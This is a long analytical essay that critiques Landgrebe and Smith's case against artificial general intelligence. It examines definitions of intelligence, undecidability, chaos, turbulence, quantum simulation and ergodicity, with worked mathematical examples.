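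In the 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith give a more general reason for ruling out other designs. They say engineers can build a device that meets given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts the device's behaviour. The model in B1, by contrast, has to predict the system that the device emulates. Engineers have the complete code of a trained network, and Landgrebe and Smith class every such network as a mathematical model. The engineers may lack a guarantee that the network will behave well in every situation, but that could be so whether or not it imitated a brain. Landgrebe and Smith also reject machines that evolve, arguing that engineers always build a machine from a model with a fixed phase space.

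### Rewards and tasks

Many AI researchers define intelligence in a way that makes no reference to brains. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version, which Landgrebe and Smith take from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and criticise in their 2021 paper, starts from the total reward that an agent π can expect in an environment μ:

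V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1.

Here *rᵢ* is the reward at step *i*, and E stands for the expected value. The agent's intelligence is the weighted sum of these totals over a set of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. A 10-bit program gives the environment a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gives it a weight of about one in a million. An agent scores high by earning rewards in many environments, and the simple ones count most.

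Landgrebe and Smith argue that this formula is too weak to capture even the intelligence of an insect. They say that μ is static and so cannot represent a predator that watches its prey and follows it through changing surroundings. This seems to confuse a rule with the states it produces. The rule 4*x*(1 − *x*) stays the same while *x* changes at every step, and μ could likewise describe a field in which the prey runs away. A better objection would start from K(μ), which requires that a program can describe the environment. Landgrebe and Smith deny that any program can fully describe a natural environment. If they are right, which depends on B2, the formula leaves out the world we live in.

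They also argue that adding up rewards step by step cannot reproduce the erratic rewards in a fruit fly's life, and that nobody can generate such rewards to train an agent. This is a problem for *training* agents by reward, but a formula for scoring them only has to add up rewards, not generate them. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) makes the more basic criticism that the formula presupposes a clearly defined goal and a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. People often work out what they want as they go along, and their actions change their surroundings in ways that nobody specified beforehand.

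There are reasons to doubt reward as a definition of intelligence, but Rodney Brooks's definition, which Landgrebe and Smith use instead, does not fit AGI well either. It requires the ability to move around, so an ant meets it but a paralysed mathematician does not. Landgrebe and Smith use the definition only for basic intelligence, and infer that if machines cannot reach the level of an insect, they cannot reach ours. This assumes that machines must acquire abilities in the order in which animals evolved them. Programs that play Go superbly but could not survive in a garden as an insect does suggest that this assumption is false.

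Other definitions of AGI describe what the machine must be able to do. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require it to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, based on those that psychologists measure in people. Rapaport describes AGI as a single system that does most or all of the tasks of today's specialised programs in a coordinated way. Landgrebe and Smith themselves spoke in 2019 of machines whose behaviour mimics human intelligence.

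Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 account of intelligence puts far more weight on surprise than these do. Developers can prepare a machine for a published list of abilities, and a high score might not carry over to problems outside the list. But none of these definitions requires the machine to emulate a brain, so A2 does not follow from the meaning of "AGI". A2 is true only if every other design would fail in practice. To show this, they have to rely on the difficulty of the environment, as they did in 2021. Simon objects to that argument because people do not have adequate models of their environment either.

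### Whether equal performance is intelligence

Some philosophers deny that performance, however good, is enough for intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its answers. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine would converse as well as a person for the whole hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster because its programmers had done all the thinking.

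No one could build this machine. A text of 1,000 characters, drawn from 30 letters and punctuation marks, has 30^1000 possible versions, or about 10^1477. Even if only two characters made sense at each point, there would be 2^1000, or about 10^301, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Any real machine that converses well for long enough must therefore work out most of its answers from a much smaller store. GPT-3, for example, has only 175 billion parameters. We can't dismiss such a machine's performance as the work of Block's table, though this doesn't prove that the machine is intelligent.

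Block's example shows that intelligence could depend on what happens inside a machine, but it doesn't support the idea that the inside has to resemble a brain. An alien might think by a process quite unlike ours, and we would have no reason to class it with a lookup table.

Landgrebe and Smith have a separate reason for denying that machines have minds. Following the philosopher John Searle, they hold that what a computer does has mental significance only for the people who observe it, much as a dollar bill is money only because people treat it as money. If they are right, a machine could pass every performance test without being conscious. It would still be an AGI by the second half of their definition, which requires only coping.

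They could change the definition so that coping counts only if it involves real intelligence. That would exclude Block's machine and make A1 true by definition. But the conclusion that AGI is impossible would then be compatible with machines that do everything people do, equally well, without being intelligent, and such machines could still be powerful.

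## What mathematics has proved about prediction and computation

The book says that B2, the claim that nobody can build a predictive model of a complex system, is true for a priori mathematical reasons. If so, a theorem should support it. Mathematicians have proved four kinds of results that sound like B2 and are easy to confuse. Some problems have no *closed-form solution*, meaning no finite formula in familiar functions. Some have no *algorithm*, meaning no mechanical procedure that gives the right answer in every case. Others have an algorithm, but it would take more time or memory than anyone will ever have. And for some systems, *long-range prediction* is impossible because small errors in the starting state grow too fast.

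One of these can be true without the others. The chaotic rule that replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*) does have a closed-form solution:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ · arcsin √x₀).

Anyone who knew x₀ exactly could use this formula to calculate the thousandth value directly. But a measured x₀ contains some error, and the factor 2ⁿ doubles the error's effect at every step, so long-range prediction still fails.

### The halting problem

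Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop on that input. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. We could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

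This proof rules out every possible H, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas Landgrebe and Smith survey the available methods and so don't show what an unknown method might do.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but we can easily tell for many particular programs. Rice's theorem, which *More Really is Different* (2008) explains, extends the result to any non-trivial question about how a program's outputs depend on its inputs. For example, no general algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program squares its input. Yet a beginner can write a program that squares its input and prove that it does. If "copes with the world as well as people do" were an exact property of a program's outputs, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm could pick out all the programs with that property, but engineers might still be able to build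 a program that has it.

### Predicting the planets

The book's other main example is the lack of an analytical solution to the *n*-body problem. Newton solved the problem for two bodies. His method relies on finding enough conserved quantities, such as energy, to determine the motion. In the late nineteenth century, Heinrich Bruns and Henri Poincaré showed that this method doesn't work for three bodies.

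In 1912, however, the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman published a solution for three bodies in the form of an infinite series. The series converges, so adding more terms gets us as close as we like to the true positions at any time, except in some cases where the system has no overall rotation. Qiudong Wang found a similar solution for any number of bodies in 1991. Sundman's series converges so slowly that, by an estimate from 1930, we would need about 10^8,000,000 terms to match the accuracy of astronomical observations. So the book's example is impossible to solve analytically only if an infinite series doesn't count as an "analytical solution", and the series is of no practical help.

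Astronomers use numerical integration instead. They start with the position *x* and velocity *v* of each body, calculate its acceleration *a* from Newton's law, and move everything forward by a short time *h*:

v → v + a·h, then x → x + v·h.

They repeat this many times, using more refined versions of the same method and adding small corrections from general relativity. The resulting predictions are accurate enough to steer spacecraft to other planets.

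The planets' motion is also chaotic. Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that the inner solar system has a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. If we know the Earth's position to within a kilometre, the error in our forecast will grow to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, in roughly 5 × ln(150,000,000) ≈ 94 million years. Beyond that we can't say where on its orbit the Earth will be, but we can still use simulations to learn what might happen. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years from almost identical starting states. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit stretched enough to allow a collision with Venus or the Sun.

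Landgrebe and Smith accept that the solar system comes close to being a logic system if we consider only gravity. Its chaos is enough to make it complex under their 2024 rule. Chaos alone therefore can't make an adequate model impossible.

### Turbulence

Turbulence is a harder case. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, the book claims that turbulence "cannot be modelled in a way that allows the computation of its flows". Physicists do have equations for the motion of fluids, named after Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes:

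∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure divided by its density, ν its viscosity and *f* any outside force. The second equation is the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. The difficulty comes largely from the term (u·∇)u, which represents the fluid carrying its own motion along. This process lets large eddies break up into smaller ones.

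Kolmogorov's 1941 theory describes this break-up statistically. Energy enters in eddies of some large size L and passes to smaller and smaller ones at a rate ε, until viscosity turns it into heat in eddies of size

η ≈ (ν³/ε)^(1/4).

Kolmogorov assumed that between these two sizes the statistics depend only on ε and the size of the eddy. It follows that the energy at wavenumber *k* (a large *k* means small eddies) is proportional to ε^(2/3) · k^(−5/3). Measurements in wind tunnels and in the sea agree well with this formula. The theory is less accurate for rare, violent fluctuations, and nobody has derived their statistics from the Navier–Stokes equations. Landgrebe and Smith are right that hopes of a complete theory have faded, but Kolmogorov's formula, which he never meant as a way to predict a particular flow, still works for many purposes.

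Engineers can compute a particular flow by solving the equations on a grid fine enough to capture the smallest eddies, a method called *direct numerical simulation*. They can use Kolmogorov's theory to estimate roughly how much computation this requires. The Reynolds number is Re = UL/ν, where U is the flow's speed, L its size and ν its viscosity. The ratio of the flow's size to that of its smallest eddies, L/η, grows as Re^(3/4), so a three-dimensional grid needs about Re^(9/4) points. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, so the total work grows roughly as Re³. Multiplying the Reynolds number by ten therefore multiplies the work by about a thousand. At Re = 1,000, the formula gives about 6 million grid points, which is easy to handle. At Re = 10⁷, a typical order of magnitude for an airliner's wing, it gives about 6 × 10¹⁵.

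So the book's claim is too strong. People can compute turbulent flows, but the computation required soon becomes prohibitive, and chaos prevents long-range forecasts of individual eddies. In Landgrebe and Smith's own example, the blood vessels that supply the brain, Reynolds numbers are mostly in the hundreds, so computing the flow would be less of a problem than measuring the exact shape and elasticity of one person's vessels.

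In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the theorem for a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force. If the proof is correct, it would bear on whether the equations always describe a possible fluid, but not on whether anyone can simulate turbulence or model a brain.

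Outside mathematicians have not fully verified the written proof. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean version does not always match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen, who led that study, still thinks the Lean code reflects a solution. Lei and Ren have since published part of a more readable account in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026).

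### Undecidable physics

Some physical systems do raise questions that no algorithm can answer. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 how to turn a Turing machine into a moving point. Suppose the tape contains only 0s and 1s. We can read the digits to the right of the head as a binary fraction *x*, so that 1011 becomes 0.1011, or about 0.69 in decimal. The digits to the left give a second fraction, *y*, and the tape becomes a point in a square. When the head moves by one place, one coordinate roughly doubles and the other halves, so each step of the machine stretches the square in one direction and squeezes it in the other. (The full construction also encodes the machine's current instruction.)

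The machine halts if and only if the point eventually enters a certain region. An algorithm that could always tell whether the point gets there would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Moore also argued that a particle in a suitable force field would follow the same path, although *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) points out that he only outlined how to design the field. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) calls this unpredictability more extreme than that of chaos, because it remains even when we know the starting point exactly.

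There are similar results elsewhere in physics. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, from a description of how a material's particles interact, whether the material has a *spectral gap*, a minimum energy needed to lift it out of its lowest-energy state. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and colleagues constructed a steady fluid flow that is *Turing complete*. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) defines this to mean that each starting configuration of some universal Turing machine has a corresponding point and region, and the machine halts exactly when the fluid's path from that point enters the region. The fluid has no viscosity and flows in a three-dimensional space whose geometry the researchers chose for the purpose.

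None of these theorems establishes B2. Moore's result and the fluid result concern what happens eventually, with no time limit, and the spectral gap result concerns an infinitely large material. Over any fixed period, we can follow the rule step by step and see what happens. An AGI doing a pharmacist's job would not have to determine what a pharmacist would do after an unlimited number of prescriptions.

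The constructions also need unrealistic precision. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) explains that keeping track of *n* squares of tape takes a precision of about 2^(−n). For a hundred squares, we would have to know the point's position to within about 10^(−30) of the width of the square containing it. Random disturbances in a warm brain would wipe out such tiny differences. A brain might still compute in a way that needs less precision, but then a computer could carry out the same computations.

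Undecidability does not follow Landgrebe and Smith's division between complex systems and logic systems either. Turing first proved undecidability for machines, and Landgrebe and Smith class every computer as a logic system. *Undecidable problems* (2012) describes a similar result for neural networks. With one particular matrix of whole-number weights, no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether the network will ever reach zero.

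Yet a universal Turing machine can emulate any of these systems exactly, even when no algorithm can determine in general where the system will end up. Emulation doesn't require knowing the outcome ahead of time, so if B1 requires a model that lets us predict the system's behaviour, this can only mean a model we can run.

### Two senses of "cannot"

Rapaport distinguishes two ways to read B2. The *Epistemic Cannot* is the claim that no currently known mathematical methods can model complex systems. The *Logical Cannot* is the claim that no other methods could do so either. He accuses Landgrebe and Smith of asserting the second while giving evidence only for the first.

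The book's wording often supports him. It states that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", and that nobody can model the central nervous system with any "existing form of mathematics". It grants that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but relies on Feynman and Heisenberg to rule out the revolution that would be needed. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus. He also doubts that the book's survey of existing methods is complete. It lists three types of logic that a Turing machine can compute, and he names three more, including relevance logic, which researchers at his and Smith's university have worked on for about forty years.

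Rapaport thinks the book comes closest to a logical argument when it says that even an approximation of a complex system must fail because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". He takes this as a claim about computational difficulty, and replies that people can solve many cases of problems that are very hard in general. The claim reads more naturally as a description of chaos, but chaos only rules out long-range forecasts of a single trajectory, as it does for the planets.

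In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith appeal to thermodynamics. They call it a major insight of physics that non-ergodic, driven systems with changing state spaces elude mathematical modelling. They think the limit lies in our mathematical abilities, which almost certainly have a biological basis and let us describe only regularities. Rapaport had pointed out that a textbook they rely on calls complex systems "algorithmic". They answer that natural processes follow laws, but that we can't work out these laws and state them comprehensively.

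The laws of thermodynamics don't restrict which equations people can discover, and physicists have even found exact equations for some driven systems. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski showed that

⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩ = e^(−ΔF/kT),

where W is the work done on a system that starts in equilibrium at temperature T, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, ΔF is the difference in free energy (roughly, the energy available for work) and the brackets stand for an average over many repetitions. The equation holds however violently someone drives the system. It is nowhere near a model of an organism, but it shows that being driven doesn't put a system beyond exact mathematics.

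The appeal to biology is a forecast about human brains, which is awkward for Landgrebe and Smith because they hold that nobody can model brains adequately. They could reply that we sometimes know a limit without a complete model, as we know that nobody will ever run at 200 km/h. But we know a good deal about the strength of muscle and bone, and nobody has comparable measurements of mathematical ability.

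A limit on human brains might not apply to mathematics discovered with machines, either. If OpenAI's proof is correct, an AI system has settled a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. Finding a new mathematics of complex systems would take much more than that, but the biological argument doesn't rule out machines helping to find one.

### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

Some critics think physics settles the question in favour of AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay by an anonymous reader, raises the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. According to this principle, a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. The older Church–Turing thesis does not include this claim about physical systems. Deutsch found that a classical Turing machine could not satisfy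 his principle for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal *quantum* computer that could.

Ordinary computers can approximate quantum systems, but doing so takes enormous computing resources. An exact description of *n* particles with two possible states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer can avoid writing out these numbers because its parts follow the same quantum laws.

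In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument from this principle in three steps. The brain is a finitely realisable physical system. As a closed quantum system, it evolves according to

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the energies and interactions of its particles. So a universal quantum computer could simulate it to any desired accuracy.

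They give three answers. The first is that the principle is a conjecture that modern physics doesn't support, because the models physics uses mostly fit artificial or highly idealised situations. It is a conjecture, but it could be true even if our present models are incomplete, and no known physical process violates it. The second is that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and initial state needed to simulate a brain. The third is that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one trajectory, though a living person also has only one.

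The second answer is the strongest, but it makes a large concession, because Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that the dynamics of a complex system are uncomputable once known. This distinguishes them from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that organisms are not computable at all. The concession also undermines the book's comparison with the halting problem. No general algorithm can decide whether a program will halt, even when given the program's complete text. On their account, though, we could compute the brain's dynamics if we had the missing information.

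How convincing this is depends on which information an AGI would need. One theorem supports Landgrebe and Smith's point about the initial state. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. An exact quantum copy of a living person's brain therefore seems to be out of reach, but an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of anyone.

Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists already knew the laws underlying all of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. If that is also true of the chemistry in brains, the obstacle to modelling them is the amount of computation required rather than a lack of equations. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that physics has adequate models of much less than Dirac supposed.

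An AGI would need parameter values that make it behave competently, and these could differ from the values in any actual brain. No theorem about halting, planets, fluids or quantum states shows that engineers can't find such values by fitting a program to data.

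## Whether non-ergodic systems can be modelled

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith rest B2 mainly on ergodicity, which they place "at the heart" of their argument. They hold that complex systems behave non-ergodically and that no mathematical model can capture such behaviour. In passages of their book that Rapaport quotes, they similarly describe complex systems as "out of reach" of stochastic modelling (modelling with probabilities) and state that no predictive model can fit the data these systems produce. Rapaport thinks this last step goes too far and shows at most a limit of stochastic models or of present knowledge.

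### What ergodicity means

The formal definition starts with a set of possible states, a rule T that takes each state to the next one, and a measure μ that gives each group of states a probability. Landgrebe and Smith follow the standard presentation and require T to preserve the measure:

μ(T⁻¹(A)) = μ(A) for every group of states A,

where T⁻¹(A) is the group of states that T sends into A. In words, if we pick the starting state at random according to μ, we have the same chance of finding the system in A at every later step. Such a process is *stationary*. A group of states is *invariant* if T⁻¹(A) = A, so that no trajectory ever enters or leaves it. The system is ergodic if every invariant group has probability 0 or 1. An ergodic system therefore has no separate compartments in which a trajectory could stay for ever.

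George Birkhoff proved in 1931 what this implies for averages. Let *f* be any quantity that depends on the state and has a finite average. In an ergodic system,

lim (n→∞) (1/n) · Σ f(Tᵏx) = E[f], with *k* running from 0 to n − 1,

for almost every starting state *x*. The left side is the average of *f* along one history. The right side is its average over all states, weighted by μ.

A system can be both chaotic and ergodic. One example is the rule that replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Under its natural invariant measure, the probability that *x* lies below *c* is (2/π) · arcsin √c, and the rule is ergodic. Two runs that start close together soon separate, but for almost all starting points, a run has a long-run average of 1/2 and spends a third of its time below 0.25. The exceptional starting points together have probability 0. One of them is 0.75, where a run stays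 forever because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75.

Ergodicity is also different from predictability. Tosses of a fair coin are ergodic, because almost every long series contains about half heads, yet nobody can guess the next toss better than chance. If we instead toss a coin once and write down that result again and again, every history is all heads or all tails, while the average over histories is half heads. This process is not ergodic, yet we can predict every entry after the first.

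Landgrebe and Smith say that each particle in their undisturbed bottle of water will eventually return to exactly the position it had at a given moment. The definition of ergodicity doesn't require this, and a molecule wandering in three dimensions will almost certainly never return to exactly the same point. They may have been thinking of Poincaré's 1890 theorem that a measure-preserving system almost always comes back arbitrarily *close* to its starting state. But that theorem holds for non-ergodic systems too. If we divide the bottle with a watertight wall, a molecule on the left keeps returning near its earlier positions but never visits the right half, so averages along its path can't match averages over the whole bottle. Their other description, in terms of where a molecule is likely to be over time, is much closer to the definition.

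*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* adds that the particles behave non-ergodically once someone heats or shakes the bottle. Even so, we can calculate, without knowing where any molecule goes, that a 2-kilowatt kettle will take just under three minutes to bring a litre of water from 20 °C to the boil if little heat escapes.

### Peters's gamble

In Peters's gamble, where each round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, a stake of 1 has become, after *n* rounds with *k* wins,

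W = 1.5ᵏ · 0.6ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

and the number of wins has the same distribution as the number of heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin. This is a complete model of the game, and it yields the mean of about 131 times the stake after 100 rounds.

A player needs at least 56 wins in 100 rounds to come out ahead, and only about 14% of players manage it. More than half of the mean comes from the roughly one player in 62,000 who wins 71 rounds or more and finishes with over a million times the original stake. The average across only a thousand players would probably be far below 131.

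Whether the gamble is ergodic depends on what we measure. Landgrebe and Smith allow for this, since they define a process as non-ergodic "with respect to an observable". Wealth is non-ergodic, but its logarithm is easier to handle, because each round simply adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 or ln 0.6 ≈ −0.511. The average of these two numbers is about −0.053. Along almost every single history, the growth in log wealth per round tends to −0.053, and the average over all players is the same. The growth rate is therefore ergodic even though wealth is not. (It is the logarithm of 0.949, the typical player's growth factor.)

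Peters used the gamble to argue that economists should calculate how one person's wealth grows over time, rather than average over many people whose outcomes that person will never share. He took non-ergodicity as a reason to choose the right quantity to model. Landgrebe and Smith say that, in the same example, the ensemble average is ergodic and the individual trajectory is not. This wording is confusing, because ergodicity means that the time average and the ensemble average are equal, so neither can be ergodic alone.

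### Pólya's urn

In Peters's gamble, the odds are the same in every round, but in a process named after the mathematician George Pólya, they depend on earlier draws. We start with one red ball and one blue ball in an urn, draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. A colour that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. In almost every run, the share of red draws settles down, but it settles at a different value each time, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After 100 draws, we are as likely to have seen no reds as 50, whereas in 100 tosses of a fair coin, 50 heads are about 10²⁹ times as likely as none.

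The average over all histories is half red, while each history has its own long-run share, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet the rule for the next draw fits on one line. Thurner, Corominas-Murtra and Hanel (2017), in *The three faces of entropy for complex systems*, give it for an urn that starts with *aᵢ* balls of colour *i*, and A balls in all, and gains δ balls after each draw:

P(next draw is colour i) = (aᵢ + kᵢδ) / (A + Nδ).

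Here *kᵢ* is the number of times colour *i* has come up in the N draws so far. In the two-ball urn, the chance that the next draw is red is (1 + k)/(2 + N), where *k* is the number of red draws so far. If 80 of the first 100 draws were red, this chance is 81/102, or about 0.79, and we can be 95% sure that the share of red will settle between about 0.71 and 0.87. Over many urns, a person who always bets on the leading colour will win about 75% of the bets in the long run. With a fair coin, which is ergodic, no betting strategy wins more than half of the bets in the long run.

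In another passage that Rapaport quotes, the book calls complex systems *non-Markovian*, by which it means that their behaviour depends on more than the last one or two steps. Each draw from Pólya's urn depends on every earlier draw, but only through the current number of balls of each colour, so a modeller needs to track only those numbers.

With many colours and strong reinforcement, one colour can take over almost completely. Thurner and colleagues find that nobody can reliably predict each colour's share from the rule and the starting balls, because the outcome depends on luck in the first few draws. They can still predict very accurately the size of the largest share, the second largest, and so on, whichever colours have them.

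Thurner and colleagues also study a ball that bounces down a staircase, landing each time on a random lower stair, so its options shrink with every bounce. The first stair it reaches among the lowest *i* is equally likely to be any of them, so it touches stair *i* in one run out of *i*, and the tenth stair from the bottom in a tenth of all runs. This 1/*i* pattern is Zipf's law, which also roughly describes how often the words in a text occur, from the most common to the rarest. They list forming a sentence among the processes whose options shrink in this way. The bouncing ball alone is non-ergodic, but if someone keeps returning it to the top, the process becomes what they call "effectively ergodic". It is then also a driven process, so a system can be driven without being non-ergodic in practice.

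*Analytical computation of frequency distributions of path-dependent processes* (2015) presents a general method for finding the most probable distribution of outcomes in processes where much depends on accidents. The method maximises an entropy formula, and each type of process needs its own formula. Researchers can in principle construct the formula from the rules that generate the process, but they have to know those rules first. Landgrebe and Smith say we cannot know them for a brain.

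### What else the argument needs

Landgrebe and Smith's warning that Peters's gamble doesn't generalise is also a reply to examples like these. They add that the gamble doesn't justify modelling non-ergodic phenomena as regular, that is, as containing recurrent patterns. They are right that success with an urn doesn't show that anyone can model a brain. But the examples do show that a non-ergodic system can be easy to model, so if brains are impossible to model, some other property must be responsible.

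A changing rule is a better candidate than non-ergodicity for what makes a system hard to model. In Pólya's urn the proportions keep shifting, but the rule for updating them stays the same. Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, according to the *ergodic decomposition* theorem. It is as if one of these were chosen at random at the start and the history followed it from then on. The draws from Pólya's urn are stationary, and a history whose share of red settles at 0.8 is statistically the same as repeated tosses of a coin that comes up red 80% of the time. Non-ergodicity therefore does not handicap a forecaster who has watched one history for long enough.

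Non-stationary processes can be much harder to model. When Landgrebe and Smith apply non-ergodicity to machine learning, they describe distribution shift, which is a failure of stationarity. This is not enough for their argument, because a non-stationary process can still be easy to model. In Peters's gamble, the distribution of wealth changes with every round, but the odds and the multipliers stay the same. A system would be impossible to model only if it had no lasting rule that we could find, whichever quantities we measured. New kinds of element might make a system impossible to model by changing its phase space, but novelty alone would not. In an urn that Fred Hoppe described in 1984, new colours keep appearing, and the chance that the next draw brings one has an exact formula.

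Landgrebe and Smith came close to saying this in 2024, when they wrote that mathematics can describe only regularities. They would then have to show that human behaviour lacks the regularities a machine would need. Language suggests that non-ergodic behaviour can have many regularities. Whether a child grows up speaking Finnish or Tamil depends on the child's history, and most people speak the same first language all their lives. An average over all of humanity would be useless for predicting one person's next word, but after a single sentence we can usually tell which language the next one will be in. Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that language models get syntax mostly right.

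People also couldn't cope in a world without lasting regularities. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing relies on drivers to brake today roughly as they did yesterday. According to Landgrebe and Smith, the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. But a response can be reliably adequate only if something about the situation indicates what to do. They could answer that brains use regularities that mathematics can't express. This might be true, but it is a separate claim about the limits of mathematics, and a process being non-ergodic is no evidence for it.

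### The dispute over "algorithmic"

*Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems* (2018), a textbook by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel, calls complex systems "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith cite it to support their claim that complex systems can't be modelled reliably enough for technology, but Rapaport points out that Thurner, Klimek and Hanel expressly deny that such systems are incomprehensible by nature. Landgrebe and Smith answer that "algorithmic" in the textbook refers to algorithms that run in nature, which is not its usual meaning in computer science.

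Thurner had explained the idea two years before the textbook. Holovatch, Kenna and Thurner (2016), in *Complex systems*, describe a complex system with two sets of equations:

dσᵢ/dt = F(σ, M) and dMᵢⱼ/dt = G(σ, M).

Here σᵢ is the state of element *i*, Mᵢⱼ is the interaction between elements *i* and *j*, and σ and M without subscripts stand for all the states and all the interactions. In most traditional physics, M stays fixed and physicists need only the equations for the states. In a complex system, states and interactions keep changing each other, as when people's friends influence how they vote and their votes influence who their friends are. Holovatch and colleagues say that nobody can solve such equations analytically. They call the dynamics "algorithmic" because an algorithm also changes its internal states as it runs. Thurner gave the same explanation to the Santa Fe Institute, a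 centre for research on complex systems, describing a process that updates the states, then the interactions, then the states again.

Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that the word describes natural processes and does not imply that a brain runs software. But if we know F and G, a computer can carry out these updates. Although no formula gives the system's future, just as none does for three planets, we can still simulate it. Holovatch and colleagues give general relativity as a "truly complex" example, since matter bends space and the shape of space changes how matter moves. Physicists have simulated merging black holes with the theory's equations since 2005, and a signal that LIGO detected in 2015 closely matched such simulations.

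For most complex systems, nobody knows F and G. Researchers can sometimes simplify the problem when interactions change much more slowly than states. In a city, people travel every day while the bus and metro lines change over years, so planners can treat the lines as fixed when they model a day's traffic. Thurner's own example for the Santa Fe Institute is health care, where researchers use insurance records at intervals of about six months to follow how patients' health and their contacts with doctors change together. The brain is harder to simplify because connections between neurons change on many time scales, from fractions of a second to years, so there is no clean separation between slow changes in interactions and fast changes in states. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly use this against anyone who hopes to apply the textbook's methods to the brain.

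The textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems* doesn't settle the dispute for either side. According to McClintock's (2019) review, it describes the theory as far from complete, comparing it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s or a partly excavated mosaic floor, and a late chapter considers whether the field has become stuck. Holovatch and colleagues aim for probabilistic predictions rather than exact trajectories. This work is good evidence that researchers can predict some statistics of history-dependent systems, but it neither provides a synoptic model of a brain nor gives a reason to think such a model is impossible.

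In *Towards a Definition of Complex Software System*, Žižka, Rossi and Pitner (2023) apply the textbook's ideas to software. They list non-ergodicity and dependence on history as typical features of complex software, and suggest that neural-network systems such as ChatGPT may behave like complex systems. If so, Landgrebe and Smith are wrong to class every program as a logic system. But the definition is preliminary and still needs testing. One of its conditions is that the system's order emerges from disorder, and Žižka and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to apply this to software.

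### Whether human data are ergodic

Psychologists usually measure many people a few times each, then assume the results also hold for one person over time. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar used the ergodic theorems to argue that this inference is generally safe only if everyone follows the same dynamics and those dynamics are stationary. People differ too much to meet the first condition, and people who are learning or growing up don't meet the second.

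Typing shows how badly the inference can fail. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, because they have had more practice. But any one typist who speeds up will make more mistakes. A researcher who had only the comparison between typists would wrongly conclude that speeding up reduces mistakes.

Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus checked for this kind of mismatch in 2018, using six sets of repeated measurements. Birkhoff's theorem applies to the spread of a quantity as well as to its average, so in an ergodic process one person's results should vary over time about as much as different people's results vary at one moment. They used as many measurements per person as there were people, to make the comparison fair. The averages agreed to some extent, but the variance within individuals was two to four times the variance across the group. They concluded that researchers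 may be overestimating how accurately group statistics describe individuals.

Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried replied in 2019 that ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for a group result to hold for individuals. For example, a drug might raise everyone's heart rate by ten beats a minute. Heart rate is non-ergodic because people have different resting rates, but a group study can still discover the drug's effect.

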